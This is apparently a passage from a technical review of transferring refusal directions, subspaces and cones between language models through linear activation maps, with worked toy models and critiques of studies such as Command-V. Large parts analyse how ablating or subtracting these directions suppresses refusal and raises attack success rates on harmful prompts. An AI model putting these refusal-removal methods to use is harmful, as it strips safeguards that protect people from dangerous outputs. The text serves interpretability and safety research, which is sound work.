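Partial transfer does not require any extra dimensions. Suppose that refusal depends on one direction w, that a harmful prompt has a signal of size s along it, and that the map produces a vector r̂ at an angle ε from w. The activation's component along r̂ is s cos ε. Removing r̂ subtracts a vector of that length, and the part of this vector that lies along w is s cos² ε. The signal that remains is

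s − s cos² ε = s sin² ε

When adding the vector, a researcher can make up for the error by dividing the strength by cos ε.

| Mapping error | Cosine similarity with the correct direction | Signal left after removal | Strength needed for the same effect when adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.97 | 7% | 1.04 times |
| 30° | 0.87 | 25% | 1.15 times |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50% | 1.41 times |
| 60° | 0.50 | 75% | 2.00 times |
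| 75° | 0.26 | 93% | 3.86 times |

In the toy model with one readout, removal works if at most five sixths of the signal remains, so the direction can be off by up to 66°. If the model refused by a wider margin, the error would have to be smaller.

Researchers do adjust the strength in practice. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* selects a new strength for each transferred vector on validation prompts, because the map can change the vector's effective scale. This adjustment has a limit, because at an error of 75° most of the added vector points in a direction irrelevant to refusal, and adding it at high strength could make the output incoherent.

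Errors of this kind are common enough that a shortfall by itself is weak evidence about refusal. Ridge regression can change a vector's direction by shrinking some components more than others. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors transferred by rotation scored an average of 5.6 points below native ones on a measure of steering quality, across various concepts. Sadeghi and Becker also found that transfer lost part of the steering effect for truthfulness and sentiment. Maps will probably lose some of the effect for refusal too.

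A single attack success rate is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the target has two triggers, the prompts are split evenly between them, and the transferred vector is exactly b₁. The model then answers 50% of the prompts.

Now suppose the model has one readout with a threshold of 5, the prompts' signals range evenly from 10 to 30, and the mapping error is 30°. A quarter of each signal remains, so the signals now range from 2.5 to 7.5 and half are still above the threshold. The model again answers 50% of the prompts. In the first situation, the remaining refusals all concern one kind of request, while in the second they are for the prompts that had the strongest signals originally.

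### When zero is not neutral

So far, harmless prompts have been at (0, 0), which makes removing a direction look more natural than it is. Removal sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that this component need not normally be zero for prompts the model answers.

Removing the readout direction can fail completely even when refusal has one dimension and the vector is exact. If everything in the single-readout model is shifted by (−4, −4), harmless prompts sit at (−4, −4) and harmful ones at (−1, −1), and the model refuses if the sum of the coordinates exceeds −3. Removing the direction moves both kinds of prompt to (0, 0), where the sum is above the threshold, so the model refuses all of them.

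Marshall and colleagues correct for this by setting the component to its average on harmless prompts:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ(harmless)

In the shifted toy model, this moves harmful prompts to (−4, −4), and the model stops refusing them. The full method then adds a chosen multiple of the difference in means, where 0 corresponds to the harmless average and 1 to the harmful average. The method was tested on ten models, including a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. In that model, ordinary removal produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text.

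Ordinary removal works well in many transformers, so the problem may be small there. But a researcher who transfers a direction to an unfamiliar architecture should check for this problem before concluding that refusal has several dimensions. The check requires only running harmless prompts through the target model, because the correction uses their average activation.

### Three predictions for transfer

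If a transferred direction works only partly because the target has extra refusal dimensions, three things should follow.

**Transfer should impair removing the direction more than adding it.** Separate triggers for refusal would produce this asymmetry, which Joad and colleagues found within single models. But mapping error would also produce it, according to the sin² ε formula, and removal can also fail when the neutral point is not at zero. Not finding the asymmetry could therefore count against extra dimensions, but finding it would be only weak evidence for them.

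The strength of vector subtraction can be adjusted, unlike that of removal. With four triggers, removing the average direction takes away 3 units along it and leaves 4.5 on the active trigger. Subtracting 6 units along the same direction instead leaves 3 on the active trigger, which is low enough to end refusal.

This could explain some puzzling results. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the difference in means and got past refusal on 85% of harmful prompts in Llama 3.2 3B and 83% in Qwen3 8B. In other experiments, removing a single vector from these models gave a compliance score of 15% and an attack success rate of 7%. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different prompts and judges, and Cheng and colleagues turned off Qwen's written reasoning. Still, it suggests that when removing a direction fails to stop a model from refusing, another intervention along that direction may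 work.

**The surviving refusals should cluster by kind of request.** Testing this requires results for each category, because an overall success rate would hide the pattern. Clustering could also occur if refusal had only one dimension, provided the model refuses some kinds of request more strongly than others. For example, a mapping error of 30° would reduce a signal of 30 for crime to 7.5 and a signal of 10 for legal advice to 2.5. If the model refuses only when the signal is above 5, only the refusals about crime would survive.

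It would be much better evidence if one transferred direction ended refusals about crime but not those about missing information, and another did the opposite, because a difference in strength could not explain both results. Joad and colleagues' removal tests in Gemma 2 9B show only half of this pattern. The best single vector ended nearly all safety and policy refusals but fewer than half of the others. The directions computed from those other categories ended at most 4.7% of the refusals in their own group, so they did not behave like the toy model's triggers.

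With four triggers, even a perfect estimate of the average direction leaves refusal intact, so the target's native direction should do just as badly as the transferred one. If the native direction succeeds where the transferred one fails, the map between the models is the more likely cause.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* makes the right comparison by removing transferred, native and random directions from the same target model. In all six transfers between models, removing the transferred direction raised the attack success rate about as much as removing the native one, and removing the random direction did not. But the map for this test was fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, so it may have largely reproduced the native direction. In that case, the two would have performed alike regardless of how many dimensions refusal has.

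The native direction also has to be well estimated. A weak estimate, like the difference in means in Piras and colleagues' tests of Gemma 2 9B, could make it seem that no single direction works. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that a direction partway between the best probe and the difference in means steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means. The gain shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts to compute and test the directions.

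In one situation, extra dimensions cause a transfer to fail while the native direction succeeds. Suppose the source model relies almost entirely on the first trigger and the target relies equally on both. An accurate map would carry the source's direction to b₁, which stops refusals on only half of the target's prompts, while the target's own average direction stops them on all of the prompts. To distinguish this from a mapping error, the researcher would have to check whether the surviving refusals were for the second kind of request, including requests the target had refused only weakly.

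## Transferring several directions instead of one

If a target model relies on several refusal directions, a researcher could transfer several from the source model. No published study appears to have transferred a refusal cone or subspace, although *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* cites two preprints on "rotational safety transfer" that may be related. The closest experiment transferred a small trained module that acts through eight dimensions. Moving a subspace is mathematically simple, but a good result would be easy to misinterpret.

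### Choosing directions in the source model

Estimating a single direction takes only one set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, but estimating a subspace takes prompts that cover many kinds of refusal. Harmful requests alone would probably miss some over-refusals. In Maskey and colleagues' study, the harmless tasks that the model wrongly refused had activations among those of prompts it answered.

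Prompts for different kinds of refusal should also match in topic and wording, as in Son and colleagues' sets of four. At every layer, the two harmless prompts in a set resembled each other more than the two that called for refusal. Shared templates therefore cannot explain why the knowledge-based and safety-based refusal directions were so similar.

Once there is a direction for each category, singular value decomposition turns them into an orthonormal basis ranked by size. Suppose that eleven category directions of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, which is typical of Joad and colleagues' results in Gemma 2 9B. The squared singular values are then

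1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, once, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, ten times

The largest component holds 55% of the total, and the other ten hold 4.5% each. These percentages don't settle how many dimensions to use, so the researcher has to decide by removing directions from the source model and measuring refusal. Directions from self-organizing maps or classifiers require the same test. Minor directions should be tested together with the main one, because Winninger found that removing them was much less effective when the main direction stayed in place.

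It would be best to fix the number of directions, k, before looking at the target model's refusals. Otherwise, k can be tuned to the target, which gives the transferred subspace an advantage over a single transferred direction.

### Fitting a map that carries all of them

The map has to be accurate along every direction in the basis, and its overall error is a poor measure of this. If the refusal directions account for 1% of the variance in the activations, a map could explain the other 99% and miss all of them.

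A more useful check tests each direction separately. The researcher picks new texts that score high or low along the direction in the source model and averages each group's activations in both models. The researcher then compares the actual difference between the two averages in the target model with the difference the map predicts. Mapping the direction to the target and back is a weaker check. It can reveal a direction that the map loses, but a rotation between models of equal width always returns a vector to its starting point, even if it sent the vector to the wrong place in the target.

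A map fitted on harmful prompts can rebuild the target's own refusal direction, as shown earlier. If the texts cover every category of refusal, a flexible map can rebuild the whole native subspace. One remedy is to fit the map on ten categories and transfer the direction for the eleventh. Even that test is partly compromised. With cosine similarities of 0.5, the share of the eleventh direction's squared length that lies in the span of the other ten is

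10 × 0.5² / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 45%

A map that fits the ten categories exactly will turn this part into the same combination of the target's native directions, so only the remaining 55% tests whether the map works for a new kind of refusal.

The rank of the map also matters, because a map of rank 4 cannot preserve five independent directions. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) fitted low-rank maps between models to transfer reasoning. With 512 example prompts, the error rose once the rank exceeded about 128, which they attribute to overfitting. But the rank that gave the best reasoning scores varied from 1 to 1,024 across models and tests, so their results offer no general rule for choosing the rank.

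### Moving a subspace and a cone

Let V be a matrix whose k columns are the orthonormal source directions. The map turns them into the columns of MV, which usually have different lengths and are no longer at right angles. QR decomposition restores an orthonormal basis:

MV = QR

The columns of Q span the same space as those of MV, and R is a triangular matrix that records how to rebuild MV from Q. To remove the whole subspace from a target activation y, the researcher computes

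y′ = y − QQᵀy

Removing the mapped vectors one after another would not have the same effect as removing their span. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 1). Removing the first vector gives (0, 1), and removing the second then gives (−0.48, 0.64), which again has a component along the first. Removing the plane they span gives (0, 0).

The diagonal entries of R show how much each mapped vector adds to those before it. Here they are 1 and 0.6. An entry close to zero means that the map has almost merged one direction with the others or shrunk it to nothing. QR decomposition still produces a column of length 1, but that column may consist largely of mapping error.

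Transferring a subspace can avoid some of the errors that occur when transferring a single direction. In the earlier ridge regression example, the map shrank one half of a refusal direction much more than the other, and removing the transferred direction left 29% of the refusal signal. If the two halves are transferred as separate basis vectors, the shrinkage changes only their lengths, and removing the plane they span leaves none of that signal.

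This also means that removing several transferred directions can work better even when refusal has one dimension. Suppose the target refuses along a single direction w, and each of k transferred vectors has a cosine similarity c with w, with errors at right angles to one another. Their span captures

kc² / (1 − c² + kc²)

of w's squared length. With c = 0.5, one vector captures 25% and five capture 62.5%. But the average of the five vectors, used as a single direction, also captures 62.5%. A test should therefore compare the whole subspace with the best single vector inside it. If that vector does equally well, the extra directions only helped to locate it.

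Refusal cones move in a similar way. Because the map is linear,

M(λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k) = λ₁Mb₁ + … + λ_k Mb_k

The coefficients stay non-negative, so the image of a cone is also a cone, generated by the mapped basis vectors. The columns of Q may lie outside this cone. In the example above, the second column is (0, 1), which is not between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Q is the right basis for removing the subspace, but a researcher who wants to add a direction from the cone should combine the mapped vectors instead.

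Mapping a refusal cone from the source model to the target might not produce a refusal cone there, because the map is fitted to activations and contains no information about how later layers use them. Suppose that both models have identical activations, with harmful prompts at (3, 3), so the perfect map leaves every vector unchanged. The source refuses if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 5, while the target refuses if x₁ exceeds 2. Adding enough of (0, 1) causes refusal in the source and removing it ends refusal, but neither change affects refusal in the target.

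There is some evidence that different models use their activations similarly. For each of many words, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. Late in the network, the arrangement of these directions had a similarity of 0.78 across model families (1 means identical), compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. But refusal involves more than producing one word, so this supports subspace transfer only indirectly.

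A transferred cone therefore needs its own behavioral test, such as the random sampling that Wollschläger and colleagues used on their cones. The weakest directions matter most, because the average result could be good even if one edge of the cone no longer works. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a comparable failure within single models. For some languages, the model represents a request as harmful, but this representation overlaps too little with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

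### Comparing subspaces with principal angles

Principal angles measure how closely the transferred subspace matches the target's own. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of vectors, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to that pair, and so on, up to k angles. If Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of

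Q₁ᵀQ₂

are the cosines of these angles. Averaging the squared cosines gives an overlap score between 0 and 1:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

The overlap expected by chance is k/d, where k is the number of directions and d is the model's width. A random unit vector has a squared length of 1, spread evenly on average over all d dimensions, so a fixed k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of it on average. The same holds for every column of a random basis. For five directions in a model of width 4,096, the chance level is 5/4,096, or about 0.0012.

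Researchers should report every angle between the subspaces, because the average can mislead. If two five-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise unrelated, their overlap is about 0.2, which is more than 160 times the chance level even though four of the five directions don't match.

The chance level is also too easy to beat, because activations vary mostly within a small part of the space. If they effectively occupied 100 dimensions, two unrelated subspaces within them would have an overlap of 0.05. A stricter baseline would use subspaces computed from arbitrary groups of ordinary prompts.

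Even large angles do not prove that a transfer failed, as Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment vectors showed.

### Experiments that come close

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect subspaces to transfer. They propose that models trained on similar data share one universal set of features, which each model projects into its own space. A single linear map with an offset could then carry many directions at once, except those the source model lacks the capacity to represent.

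Their direct evidence for this is weak. They took 16,384 feature vectors from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and predicted them from those of another autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The remaining error was about 114, which they consider small. But if every feature vector has length 1, as is common in sparse autoencoders, the whole set has a norm of √16,384 = 128, and the fit explains only about 21% of the squared length. A regression with 3,584 inputs would explain about 22% of the squared length of 16,384 unrelated vectors through overfitting alone.

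Their steering results are better evidence, though they concern single vectors. A refusal vector transferred between the two Gemma models had about the same effect as the target model's own vector, whichever model it came from. The test averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength and used layers where steering already worked in both models.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also transferred only one direction for a behavior with several dimensions. They compared activations on the same questions with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. The effective rank of the differences, which depends on how evenly the variation is spread across directions, was 4 to 12. They transferred either the average difference or the first principal component of the differences.

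Transferring a single direction was often enough to improve accuracy. A direction from Qwen1.5 14B raised the 7B base model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 8.0% to 20.1%, slightly above the 17.9% it reached when asked to reason step by step. The gain depended on what the target model could already do. On another test, a direction from Gemma 2 2B raised the 9B model's accuracy from 3.0% to 60.1%, while the reverse transfer raised the 2B model's only from 5.8% to 9.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had also helped the 9B model far more than the 2B model. If refusal works in the same way, one direction could trigger it in a model that can already refuse, even if refusal in that model has several dimensions.

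Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, came closest to transferring a refusal subspace. They trained an adapter, a small module that changes a model's activations, to make Llama models refuse jailbreaks. At each layer where it acts, the adapter adds

A(Bx + c)

to the activation x. B has eight rows, which measure eight features of the activation, and A has eight columns, which are the directions the adapter can write. To use the adapter in a target with activation y, Wang and colleagues converted y to the source's space with a map N, applied the adapter, and converted its output back with a second map M:

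M A(BNy + c)

The eight writing directions therefore become MA, as in subspace transfer, and the eight reading rows become BN, following Sadeghi and Becker's rule for transferring probes. The maps came from 1,030 general prompts, so they did not copy the target's average response to jailbreaks.

The table shows how often each target answered 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and refused 221 harmless prompts that resemble them, in percent.

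| Target and adapter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no adapter | 36.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own adapter | 28.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter from the 3B model | 20.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no adapter | 31.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, its own adapter | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, adapter from the 8B model | 16.4 | 14.5 |

Both transfers strengthened refusal, and the transfer to the 8B model did so more than training an adapter directly on that model. They also increased over-refusal, especially in the 3B model, so part of the effect is a general tendency to refuse. Wang and colleagues compared the transferred adapters with directly trained ones but not with a single transferred direction, so it is unclear whether all eight dimensions mattered.

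*Command-V* also transferred adapters trained to suppress refusal. These worked in many models, more often when both models were from the same family, but every transfer to Gemma 2 2B had little effect. Extra refusal dimensions probably don't explain this, because Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed most refusals in that model with a single direction found in the model itself. The maps between the models' activations may have been the problem. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, the *Command-V* method scored 0.54 to 0.63 on a test of matching activations between models, while maps that also learned which layers to pair scored 0.81 to 0.85.

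### The same mixture in every model

Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, argues that refusal is a mixture of concepts that different models share, and that the weights in this mixture are the same in each model:

r(source) ≈ A(source) w

r(target) ≈ A(target) w

Each matrix A has 20 columns, one for each concept, such as legal language, mathematics or uncertainty. Cristofano computed each column as a difference in means, separately in the two models but from the same prompts. The 20 weights in w come from the source model. If the hypothesis is right, one mixed direction may be enough for transfer, and the difficult part is finding the correct mixture.

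Cristofano tested eight pairs of models, including pairs from different families. The target models refused 92% to 99% of harmful prompts before he used the transferred directions to suppress refusal, and 0% to 14% afterward. The least successful transfer was from Qwen3-VL 8B to Ministral 3 3B, where refusals still fell by 81 percentage points. In the same pair, random directions lowered refusals by 2.1 points, and a mixture for mathematics raised them by 1.2 points.

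The method depends on the 20 concepts spanning refusal, because it loses any part of the source direction outside their span. If the span held 60% of the direction's squared length and the target had a single refusal direction, removing the transferred direction would leave 40% of the refusal signal, even if the transfer were otherwise perfect. Cristofano acknowledges this condition and says complex visual safety rules may not meet it.

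The choice of concepts also weakens the evidence for shared weights. One concept contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, the usual way to estimate a refusal direction. Another contrasts refusals with compliant answers. Cristofano computed both in the target model, despite describing the target data as benign. A mixture that gives these concepts large weights would approximate the target's native refusal direction, even if the weights for the other concepts differed between the models. Repeating the test without the concepts related to refusal would show how much they contributed.

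Some details of the evaluation are also unclear. Cristofano reports sampling 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which contains only 100, and calls GPT-OSS-20B an anonymized internal model, although OpenAI has released a model with that name.

The results are still evidence against the idea that transfer requires several directions. Refusals in Qwen3-VL 8B fell to 5% or less with one vector per layer, whereas Winninger found that removing a single direction barely affected Qwen3 8B. The comparison is imperfect because the two models are related but different, and the studies scored responses differently. Using one vector per layer may also cover several dimensions, since vectors from different layers can point in different directions.

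Shared weights would also be compatible with a refusal subspace. Each kind of refusal could have its own column of weights in a matrix W, and A(target)W would give several directions in the target model. Trying the map on an unseen category of refusal, as described above, would test a version of Cristofano's hypothesis.

### A fair test

To find out whether several directions transfer better than one, a researcher would compare interventions in the same target, with the same prompts and judge. The target's own k-dimensional subspace gives an approximate ceiling, and random k-dimensional subspaces show the effect of general disruption. The share of the native effect that transfers is

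(transferred − random) / (native − random)

If the attack success rate is 45% for the transferred subspace, 5% for random subspaces and 85% for the native subspace, the transfer achieves half of the native effect after subtracting the random baseline: (45 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 50%. This percentage can exceed 100% if the native subspace is poorly estimated.

The comparison should also include one native direction and one transferred direction, each chosen as carefully as the subspaces. Together, the four results help to separate the possible explanations:

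| One native direction | Several native directions | One transferred direction | Several transferred directions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | Works | The extra directions make up for an inaccurate map |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Works | The target relies on several directions, and the map carries them |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | The map loses some directions, or the models refuse in different ways |
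| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | The map misses even the main direction |

The second row would be the best evidence that extra dimensions had limited the transfer. That evidence would be more convincing if no single vector in the transferred subspace worked as well as the whole subspace.

The experiment should hold out some categories of requests from every earlier step, including the choice of k. If five directions work only on the kinds of refusal used to find them, the transfer may have carried features of those topics. Results for each category would also show whether each added direction stops a different kind of refusal.

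Finally, the test has to measure any harm to the model's ordinary abilities. Removing more directions deletes more information, but the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In Winninger's experiments, Qwen3 8B kept its score on a general knowledge test after several removals, but Qwen3 14B did not. Winninger had the models write out their full reasoning for this test because the usual measure of how well a model predicts text can miss damage to reasoning.

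Random subspaces are a poor control for the damage caused by removing refusal directions, because they contain very little of an activation's length, while activations may be much larger along refusal directions. A better control would remove the same number of unrelated directions, chosen to contain the same share of the activations' length on ordinary prompts. Comparing one direction with several at equal levels of disruption would also help, since removing a larger subspace could suppress more refusals simply by disrupting the model more.

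### Adding refusal and detecting harm

A single direction may be enough for adding refusal, since any one trigger can cause a model to refuse. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* found that transferring one safety direction between image and video generators consistently reduced unsafe outputs, often by at least as much as the target's own direction did, while the outputs still matched the prompts. This intervention is similar to adding refusal, although these models do not refuse in words.

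Several directions could still help control which requests a model refuses and what reasons it gives. A test of induced refusal should therefore count how often the model refuses harmless requests and check the reasons it gives.

Detecting harm is a separate task, and one direction may be enough there too, since Sadeghi and Becker's probes usually transferred better than their steering vectors. Adding up the scores of several linear probes brings no extra dimensions, because the sum is itself one linear probe:

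c₁v₁ᵀx + … + c_k v_kᵀx = (c₁v₁ + … + c_k v_k)ᵀx

A detector uses several dimensions only if it combines the scores in another way, such as raising an alarm when any one score is high. That could help if different kinds of harmful request appear along different directions.

Researchers can also combine models for detection without an alignment map. *DataShield* (2026), a method for finding risky training data, builds one subspace for safe examples and another for unsafe examples in each of several models. Every model processes the same text, and the method measures how much more closely each model's activation matches its unsafe subspace than its safe one, then averages these scores across the models. Because the method doesn't map vectors between models, mapping errors cannot affect the result, but the researcher has to run every model on every text.
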